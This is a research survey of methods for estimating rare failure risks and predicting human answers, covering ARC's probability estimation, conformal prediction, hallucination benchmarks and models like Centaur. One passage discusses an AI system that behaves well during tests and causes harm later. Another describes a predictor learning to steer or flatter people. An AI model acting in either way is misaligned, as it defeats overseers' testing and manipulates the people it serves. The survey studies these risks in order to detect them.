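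Their own method estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. Suppose it starts with 1,000 random sets of activations and keeps the 100 that come closest to producing the target token. It copies these and changes the copies slightly, keeping each at least as close to the target as the worst of the 100, until it has 1,000 again. If it keeps the best tenth each time and reaches the target after eight stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The starting activations come from a simplified statistical model, and some estimates were far too low because that model missed rare combinations of activations.

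The best method depended on how much each kind of error counted. Parulekar and Liu's method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe may therefore prefer the less accurate method. All these tests concerned a single output token in small models, which is much simpler than deciding whether a long answer would cause irreparable harm.

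### Reading the risk from the network's weights

ARC hopes to avoid sampling by calculating how a whole distribution of inputs passes through a network, which doesn't require finding an input that causes a failure. The calculation might start with the average and spread of the inputs, work out the average and spread of the first layer's activations, and continue layer by layer to the output.

Approximating one layer at a time can lose essential information. In one of ARC's examples, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function and checks whether the two results match, which they always do. But an estimator that can't analyze the function treats the results as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. If a match meant catastrophe, it would estimate half the true risk, and more such checks could make the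 error far larger.

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported its first clear improvement over random sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with randomly chosen weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as N random samples, they sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%, even though that many samples would probably have included no examples of the event.

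These networks were untrained. Training creates relationships between activations that the current algorithms do not track, and any network that predicts a person must be trained. ARC hopes to account for these relationships by updating its estimates after each training step. Developers could then train a network directly to reduce its estimated risk, even if no training example had caused a failure.

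One reason for this work is that a capable system might deliberately behave well during testing and cause harm later. Developers may not be able to rely on catching such a system in use, because pre-deployment tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). ARC argues that even a deceptive system would occasionally mistake a test for real use. If it made that mistake once in a trillion tests, the red team would almost certainly never see it happen, but a good enough estimate of that probability could still distinguish the system from a harmless one.

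This fails if the system causes a catastrophe only on an input that the red team cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has yet solved. The probability of catastrophe on the red team's inputs could then be practically zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would give no warning.

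## Prediction sets and confidence scores in practice

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to an existing predictor, even a neural network whose workings nobody understands. It needs no hypothesis class and no limit on the VC dimension. It outputs a set of answers rather than a single one, and the set contains the true answer at a rate the developers choose, such as 90%. A large set means that the prediction is uncertain. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s.

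### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

1. Train a predictor on one part of the data and set the rest aside as *n* calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is higher the worse the true answer fits the prediction.
3. Choose a permitted error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
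4. For a new question, output every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose we want to predict what temperature a person will set their heating to, and we have 999 calibration cases. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score (0.9 × 1,000). If the score is the gap between the predicted and actual temperatures, and the 900th smallest gap is 1.5 degrees, a prediction of 20 degrees becomes a range from 18.5 to 21.5. For multiple-choice questions, the score can be 1 minus the probability the predictor gave the true answer. A cut-off of 0.8 then means that the set contains every answer to which the predictor gives a probability of at least 20%.

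The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning equally likely to arrive in any order. I.i.d. data meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The set contains the true answer whenever the new score is among the lowest 900, which has a probability of exactly 90%. This holds however bad the predictor is, but a bad predictor has high scores, so its sets are large.

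Very low error rates still require a lot of data. With fewer than 9,999,999 calibration cases, an error rate of one in ten million puts the position in step 3 past the end of the list, so the set has to contain every possible answer. At one answer a day, the person would need about 27,000 years to provide enough cases.

Coverage also differs from the error rate of a system that answers when the set contains only yes or only no, and asks the person when it contains both. A set with both always includes the true answer, so every miss falls on a question the system answers itself. If the sets miss the true answer on 10% of all questions and the system answers 20% of all questions, half of its answers are wrong.

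### Coverage for each question

The 90% is an average over questions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right for more than 95% of older patients. If one question in 10,000 is about a flood, a system with 90% coverage could miss the true answer to every flood question.

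We would prefer 90% coverage for each individual question, but no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Suppose a person rates the comfort of rooms from 0 to 100, and the temperature can take any value. Suppose also that a method guarantees 90% coverage at every temperature, whatever the pattern of ratings. Take any temperature and rating, say 20.37 degrees and a rating of 3. Now consider a second situation, identical except that one room in a billion is at exactly 20.37 degrees and the person always rates such a room 3. For the guarantee to hold in the second situation, the method must include 3 in its set for 20.37 degrees at least 90% of the time.

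But a thousand training examples have at most a one in a million chance of including such a room, so the data almost always look the same in both situations. The method must therefore include 3 about 90% of the time in the first situation too. The same argument applies to every temperature and every rating, and we can make the special room as rare as we like. So the method is no better than one that ignores the data and outputs all the ratings 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

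Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this is true for every distribution of continuous inputs. A method whose guarantee holds for every possible person must give useless prediction sets even for a person whose ratings change smoothly with the temperature. Questions in ordinary language aren't continuous, but few repeat exactly, which causes much the same difficulty.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that coverage hold within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. A crude way to meet it is to reduce the permitted error rate from α to αδ for everyone. With this method, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the patients requires 99.5% coverage overall. They proved that no method can do much better. For 90% coverage in every group as rare as the flood questions, overall coverage would have to be 99.999%, which requires at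 least 99,999 calibration answers, or 274 years' worth.

Developers can do better if they name the groups in advance and calculate a separate cut-off for each. If the flood group has eight or fewer calibration answers, a 90% target means the set must contain every possible answer, so the system in effect abstains. We would want it to do that, but developers have to think of floods before the first flood question arrives.

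More recent work aims for a weaker guarantee or tries to improve coverage on realistic data. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement than coverage for every input. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) introduces a method whose coverage for individual inputs degraded less under distribution shift on nine datasets, including traffic forecasts and epidemics. Neither paper contradicts the impossibility theorem, which concerns methods that must work for every distribution.

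### Weighting the calibration cases

If the questions change after calibration, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Average coverage can then fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. In the earlier example, where half of the new questions are about floods, this distance is about 0.5, so the guaranteed average coverage drops from 90% to about 40%.

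Actual coverage may be much higher than the theoretical minimum. *C-GRPO* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, with a target coverage of 88%. Even on very difficult science questions, coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restore the full guarantee under covariate shift when the density ratio is known. They weight each calibration score by the density ratio of its input. They also give the new question a weight and, because its true score is unknown, treat that score as infinite. The cut-off is the point below which 90% of the total weight lies.

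In the flood example, the ratio is 5,000 for flood questions and about one half for all others. A sample of 999 calibration questions probably contains none about floods, so the sample's total weight is about 500. A new flood question adds a weight of 5,000, which is 91% of the new total, so the cut-off is infinite and the set contains every answer. A new question about household budgets makes up only 0.1% of the total, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score, as before. To get a finite cut-off for flood questions, the system would need about 50,000 calibration answers, of which about five would concern floods.

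Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a coverage target of 90%. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test cases without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial shift. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. However, coverage varied more between splits, because a few cases with large weights largely determined the cut-off.

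The experiment used the true ratio, which developers seldom know. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that they must know it exactly or approximate it well. If developers do not realize that flood questions have become common, and so give them a weight of one half, the system will treat them like questions about budgets. The theorem also does not cover questions that could never have occurred in the calibration data.

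*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for errors in the weights. Its method uses a range for each weight instead of a single estimate and outputs a band of possible probability distributions for the answer. In experiments that included the design of biological molecules, where earlier results influence which molecules researchers try next, the bands were wider under stronger shifts and narrower with more data. The true weights still have to lie within the ranges.

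### Adjusting the cut-off after each answer

When the shift is unknown and can be of any size, none of these corrections applies. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a weaker guarantee is still possible in this case, namely coverage on average over a stream of questions. The method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It replaces the fixed error rate α in the calculation of the cut-off with a working value α_t, which it updates after each round *t*:

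α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005. With a target α of 0.1, every miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set, and every success raises it by 0.0005, which shrinks the next set.

The guarantee follows from the fact that α_t can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so the next round cannot be a miss and α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next round must be a miss and α_t falls. The total of all the steps is therefore limited, and after T rounds the share of misses differs from α by at most

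(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting value. If α₁ is 0.1, the number of misses is always within 181 of its target. In a million rounds, there will be between 99,819 and 100,181 misses, even if an opponent chooses every question and every answer.

Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict how much the prices of 12 stocks would vary from day to day. They show four stocks for which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over periods of about two years stayed as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. But two years contain about 500 trading days, so 90% coverage allows about 50 misses, which could all fall in the worst weeks of a crash.

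As with a regret bound, the misses can all fall on high-stakes questions. If a million questions include 1,000 high-stakes ones, even a target of one miss in 1,000 would allow the method to miss them all. The method also takes time to adjust to a sudden change. Starting from a working value of 0.1, it can miss 23 flood questions in a row before its sets contain every answer.

A system can also achieve exactly 90% long-run coverage without predicting anything, by outputting every possible answer to nine questions and no answer to the tenth. The adaptive method can drift towards this behaviour. Angelopoulos and colleagues study a close variant that moves the cut-off, and report that with a fixed step size, the chance of covering the next answer keeps returning to values near 0 and near 1, even if the data are i.i.d. Gradually shrinking the step size avoids this when the scores stabilise, but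 the method then adapts to changes more slowly.

The update also requires the true answer after every round, which the person in Christiano's example has no time to give.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Conformal methods can also test whether an input is unusual without its true answer. Developers choose a score that depends only on the input, such as how far a room's temperature is from the average. The conformal p-value of a new input is the share of all inputs so far, including the new one, whose scores are at least as high as its own. After 999 rooms between 18 and 22 degrees, a room at 30 degrees has a p-value of 1/1,000.

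If the inputs are exchangeable, a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs at most 1% of the time. A system could therefore ask the person about every input with such a p-value, and at most 1% of familiar inputs would lead to an unnecessary question. That is still up to 1,000 unnecessary questions a day if 100,000 familiar inputs arrive. The test is also not guaranteed to detect an unfamiliar input, because detection depends on the score. A score based on the length of a question would probably not distinguish a question about floodwater from one about a budget.

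A run of low p-values is much stronger evidence that the inputs have changed than a single low p-value. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that works like a series of bets against exchangeability. For instance, a gambler could start with one unit of money and multiply their total by 1/(2√*p*) after each p-value *p*. If the inputs are exchangeable, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, so the chance of ever having 100 units is at most 1%. Reaching 100 units is therefore good evidence of a change.

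Suppose the betting starts after 999 ordinary rooms. If the next room is at 30 degrees, its p-value of 1/1,000 multiplies the money by about 16, which is not enough for an alarm. A second such room multiplies it by at least 11 and takes it past 100. The test can detect a shift after two inputs, but that is too late if the first one leads to an irreparable error. If there are many ordinary inputs before the shift, the gambler will have lost most of the money by then and will need a larger number of unusual inputs to win it back.

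### Why language models guess

A language model can learn to decline a question by saying that it doesn't know. Unlike the abstentions of a "knows what it knows" learner, this behaviour has no proven guarantee, so developers have to measure how well it works. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model with 600 billion parameters for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

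Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its data. A calibrated model spreads its probability over plausible dates, most of which are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no errors. This is roughly because a large share of facts that appear only once indicates that many others are missing.

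Calibration, like coverage, is an average. Suppose a model answers 100,000 questions in a day, assigns each answer a 99.99% probability of being correct, and gets ten wrong. Its probabilities are exactly right on average, even if those ten were the only questions about floods.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, whereas abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers strictly as right or wrong. The tenth gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains false statements.

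One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. If a system should answer only when its chance of error is below one in ten million, the penalty is about ten million points.

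The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so it ranked second by accuracy. When the questions included an explanation of how errors would affect the score, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate model.

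The same paper tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced the number of correct ones, so developers who choose models by accuracy would have a reason not to use it. The method also can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

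### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge and also measures abstention. Its 6,000 questions, derived from authoritative academic and industry sources, cover 42 topics. It does not test whether a model can predict what a particular person would say. In its launch announcement (2025), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

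The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer.

This rate ranges from 4% to more than 50% among leading models. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy, lists 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

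Models can improve quickly on this measure. In September 2026, before this revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It therefore answers about 12% of them wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%.

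The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so it rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% sure. This threshold is far too low if an error could be irreparable. About 13% of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gives on this test are wrong. At that rate, a system that gave 100,000 answers a day would get about 13,000 wrong, though the model's error rate in ordinary use is probably much lower because the test questions are deliberately difficult.

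## How well human behaviour can be predicted under new conditions

A model's score on factual tests is a poor guide to how well it predicts people, because a factual question usually has one right answer, while a person's answer can depend on the day, the wording and earlier questions. Psychologists and economists have tested such predictions directly, and some changed the task between training and testing.

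### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a data set of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. A typical record describes two slot machines in words, then lists which one the participant chose in each round and what it paid. Given the record up to some round, Centaur outputs a probability for each possible next choice.

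Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on kinds of experiment not in Psych-101. The table gives the average log loss (lower is better). The tasks differ in difficulty, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
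| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44, calculated with natural logarithms, means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made. The cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, typically gave it about 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

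The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task the same. In the three-option test, the cognitive model, which had been fitted to a two-option task, did little better than guessing evenly among the options (a loss of 1.10). The logical reasoning test was furthest from the training data. Centaur still did better than Llama there, but its loss of 1.65 means that it typically gave the person's response a probability of only 19%.

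All these results are averages over thousands of choices with little at stake, so they reveal little about rare, high-stakes questions.

### Does Centaur use the task?

People often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, so a model can predict the next choice fairly well from the earlier ones without understanding the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from such patterns. It beat these models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when it could not see the earlier choices.

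Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. On all four tasks, Centaur still predicted the participants' recorded choices better than the cognitive models did. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the choices, it was still better on two. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions.

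The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants had never received it and their records show them choosing other keys. Given a record that appears to show someone repeatedly ignoring an instruction, a good model should predict that they will keep ignoring it. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it does use the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the results do not refute the broader programme but do shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers did not respond to the outlet's questions.

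Relying on earlier choices is a problem for a high-stakes predictor, even if it is a legitimate way to predict, because the person may never have made a similar choice. There is a long record to draw on when someone has chosen between two slot machines 50 times, but none when someone faces a flood for the first time.

Other critics tested Centaur on tasks where people have well-known limits. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A model can predict behaviour usefully without explaining it, but one without human memory limits can't be expected to make human mistakes on a task where those limits matter, unless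 its training data included similar mistakes.

### Predicting one choice and simulating many

A model can predict each next choice well and still generate unrealistic sequences of choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the payout rates swap after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, because people rarely switch. But if the model generates the choices itself, it will stay with whichever machine it chose first, even after the rates swap.

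In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran Centaur on this task and fed its own choices back to it. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama, which was worse at predicting the next choice, switched more realistically. On a card-sorting test outside Psych-101, a model designed for the test predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

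The two teams disagree about another slot-machine task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce the effect of having more choices left. The teams measured different things, and a simulation can match people's average earnings while missing how their choices change from round to round.

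This distinction matters for Christiano's plan to answer hard questions by combining predicted answers to easier ones, because the system would work from its own output, as Centaur did in these simulations.

Simulated people can still be useful for some purposes. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings. The team includes researchers from both the Centaur paper and Namazova's critique. The agents designed experiments, ran them on Centaur and revised whichever of two theories fit worse. After 25 cycles, the researchers tested the final two theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory had a mean squared error of 0.021, which means its predictions of the share of people choosing a given product were typically off by about 14 percentage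 points. Two standard theories had errors of 0.110 and 0.161. Theories that the same agents had developed from those ten human experiments had an error of 0.018.

Jagadish and colleagues explain that Centaur only had to show which of two theories was closer to the truth, which is easier than reproducing behaviour exactly. The task was also close to Centaur's training data, and each choice was independent of the last. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments differ more from the training data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) similarly requires developers to keep checking any simulator against new human data.

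### Random test cases and extreme ones

Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) show in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* how easily a standard test can overstate a model's accuracy. They studied a common method in which a language model turns a text into a list of numbers and a regression uses those numbers to predict behaviour. One data set contained descriptions of 777 diseases and people's ratings of how severe each one was. When they held out a random third of the diseases, the predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the true ratings. When they instead held out the third with the highest or lowest ratings, the predictions were badly wrong and average trends reversed.

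The method predicts from similar texts, so it tends to predict poorly outside the range of its training data. Suppose it was trained on how well people perform after a full night's sleep and after moderate sleep loss. The closest text to "severe sleep loss" is "moderate sleep loss", so it predicts similar performance for both. A simple theory that people do worse with every hour of sleep they lose would predict better.

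Schlegelmilch and Dome tried to predict a person's brain activity over 150 rounds of a task from texts that contained only the round number, such as "This is trial 1". When the held-out rounds were chosen at random, the median correlation was about 0.6, because brain activity in one round resembles activity in the rounds just before and after it. The correlation fell to zero when the regression had to extrapolate to a new range of rounds.

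The disease test is harsher than covariate shift because removing every disease that people rated as very severe changes the relation between text and rating in the training data. The only alarming descriptions left are those that people happened to rate as milder. The experiments show that a random test set can miss this kind of failure, but they used small, older language models with a simple regression, so Centaur or a current chatbot may not fail in the same way.

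### New people and new questions

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares how well different kinds of model transfer from one group of people to another. It uses data from 44 groups of participants who said what guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a lottery. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at only $3.

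Two of the models came from economics. Expected utility theory describes a person's attitude to risk with a single number, and cumulative prospect theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities. The other two were "black boxes", flexible machine-learning methods with no built-in theory of choice. When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested on the same group, both black boxes had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. But the difference was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than that of a random forest, one of the black boxes.

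The ranking of the methods changed when they were trained on one group and tested on another. Each method's error was divided by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. A version of conformal prediction that treats whole groups as exchangeable turns these ranges into forecasts for a new group.

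The black boxes predicted poorly when the lotteries changed, not when the people did. In data from 30 countries where almost everyone had valued the same 27 lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. But a decision tree trained only on the $10 lottery above also predicts $3 for a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise. Expected utility theory, fitted to the same single answer, predicts just under $11.

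In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When trained on one of these groups, the random forest had an error on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when trained on one of the other groups. In a revised version, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024) trained the models on some lotteries and tested them on others, and the economic models had an even larger advantage. The survey *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports a similar result for policy, where structured models produced better recommendations about cash payments to families in new places than black boxes did.

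This seems to conflict with Centaur's success on three slot machines, where the model with a built-in theory transferred badly. One likely reason for the difference is that Centaur had learned from 160 experiments and a very large amount of text, while each random forest had learned from a single group. Andrews and colleagues found that the gap between the methods narrowed when they trained the models on three groups instead of one. Broad training data can include cases similar to a new question, and a good theory can extend to questions the data do not cover. Neither helps if the data contain nothing similar and the theory is wrong for the new question.

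### Hours and years

Predictions of people's lives over several years have been much less accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine.

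The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the squared error was 20% lower than it would be from predicting the average for every family. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The test families came from the same study as the training families, so distribution shift cannot explain the poor results.

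In 2024, Lundberg and colleagues followed up by interviewing 40 of the families. They divided the errors into those that data on more families could reduce and those that it could not, because they come from events and circumstances the survey did not record.

The Challenge and Centaur used different outcomes and measures, so we cannot compare their accuracy directly. But there are good reasons to expect short-term predictions to be more accurate, starting with the shorter time in which unforeseen events can occur. Suppose each day brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that makes earlier information about a person useless. A prediction for tomorrow then has a 99.9% chance of resting on valid information, compared with 11% for a prediction six years ahead. Short-term predictions can also use the person's latest answers, and developers can correct a mistake after a day instead of years later.

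A short time scale does not help with unfamiliar questions, however, such as the first ones about a flood.

### When the same person gives different answers

Some variation in a person's behaviour would remain unpredictable even if the system knew them very well. Suppose someone is asked the same question on many days, never remembers being asked before, and says yes 80% of the time. The best prediction is yes, which is wrong one time in five, and no amount of data can reduce that error rate to one in ten million.

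If a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time, a reliable predictor should give yes a probability of 80%. Its average log loss will be about 0.72 bits, and any other fixed probability will give a higher loss. Developers must then judge the system by whether its probabilities are right, which takes many answers and is harder than counting mistakes. They can't ask the same question 100 times in a row, because the person will remember the first answer.

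Apparent randomness may also come from differences between people. Andrews and colleagues' models took only the lottery as input, so they made the same prediction for two people who valued it differently. More data about each person can reduce this error, but not the variation in one person's answers.

Some evidence suggests that Centaur's probabilities reflect real uncertainty. People take longer to respond when several options seem plausible. Binz and colleagues tried to predict nearly four million response times from how evenly each model spread its probabilities. Predictions based on Centaur's probabilities accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for those based on the cognitive models' probabilities. Both figures also include differences in how quickly participants usually respond.

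Even a system that predicts a person's answers with perfect probabilities can be dangerous if it acts on them. Suppose a tired or careless person has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a disastrous answer to any question. Someone who answers one question a day will do this about once in 27 years. A system that answers 100,000 questions a day by drawing from the same probabilities will do it about ten times a day. Always choosing the most likely answer would remove these rare slips, but the system would then no longer behave as the person does.

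### When people react to a prediction

People, unlike the weather, may change their behaviour because of a forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called this problem *performative prediction* and studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own predictions have influenced.

Suppose a person has a 30% chance of going for a run today. An app announces a probability *p* that they will run, and this encouragement raises their chance to

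0.3 + 0.5*p*.

If the app announces 30%, the real chance becomes 45%. If its developers then retrain it and it announces 45%, the real chance becomes 52.5%. With further retraining, the predictions approach 60%, where the announcement and the real chance are equal. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction stable and prove that retraining converges to a stable point if people's behaviour does not respond too strongly to changes in the model. With squared error, as here, the change in behaviour must be smaller than the change in the prediction.

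Retraining can fail if behaviour shifts by as much as the prediction does. Suppose an app announces a probability *p* that a contrary person will run, and the person then runs with probability 1 − *p*. If the app announces 30%, the real chance becomes 70%. Retraining moves the announcement to 70%, which lowers the real chance to 30%, and the predictions alternate forever. The app is correct only if it announces 50%. If it has to answer yes or no, the person can always prove it wrong by doing the opposite.

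A stable prediction also may not have the lowest error. In the first example, the expected squared error is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, where *p* is the probability the app announces. The error is 0.24 at the stable prediction of 60%, but 0.20 if the app announces that the person will certainly run. That announcement overstates the probability, since the person then runs 80% of the time, but the error falls because the person has become more predictable. A system trained to minimize its long-run error may learn to steer people this way, like the flattering system in the earlier discussion of regret.

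Developers can avoid the direct effect by not showing people the predictions about them. Indirect effects are harder to avoid. Suppose employees ask a system whether their manager would approve a request, and the system wrongly predicts that the manager would refuse all requests for training courses. The employees stop making such requests, so the manager never gets a chance to approve one, and the records contain no evidence of the error.

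### Answers that nobody collected

Data about people are often missing for reasons related to what the data would show. For example, most people rate only films they chose to watch, and they tend to choose films they expect to like. Developers usually test a recommender by hiding some of these ratings and having it predict them. This measures its accuracy on films people chose to watch, but the recommender also has to predict how they would rate films they did not choose.

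A system's measured error rate can be far from its true error rate. Suppose 1,000 people each rate 20 of 1,000 films, which covers 2% of all possible person-film pairs. A system predicts whether each person would like each film, and it is wrong on 5% of the ratings held back for testing. If nothing is known about the other pairs, its error rate over all pairs could be anywhere from 0.1% to 98.1%. More ratings of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise but would barely narrow that range.

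*No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) proves that testing on held-out data is invalid with high probability for widely used kinds of prediction in complex social systems when the data are collected passively. Passive collection means that researchers record whatever people's own choices produce. The result holds for every way of estimating the error, including causal inference methods that try to correct for missing data. As in the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, the same records can be consistent with very different values for the data that nobody recorded.

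Nickel illustrates the result with MovieLens, a popular collection of film ratings, and argues that it also applies to some uses of language models for reasoning. Simply adding more data or a few benchmarks does not solve the problem. Nickel's proposed remedies include open science and letting the people concerned help decide which data to collect.

The theorem applies to passive data collection, but a system that predicts one person can collect data actively. If the person answers one question a day, chosen at random from those the system receives, the checked questions are a fair sample of the current mix, though collecting them is slow. Random checks still miss questions that nobody sends, such as the requests that the employees stopped making.

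### Checking the assumptions behind the guarantees

Many of the guarantees for learners that abstain or reject inputs assume that each question has one fixed correct answer, but people's answers vary and their views can change. Methods that allow for random answers need far more answers from the person. The assumption is most reasonable over short periods and for questions on which the person is nearly certain, such as whether to poison a neighbour. People are nearly certain about many other catastrophic actions too.

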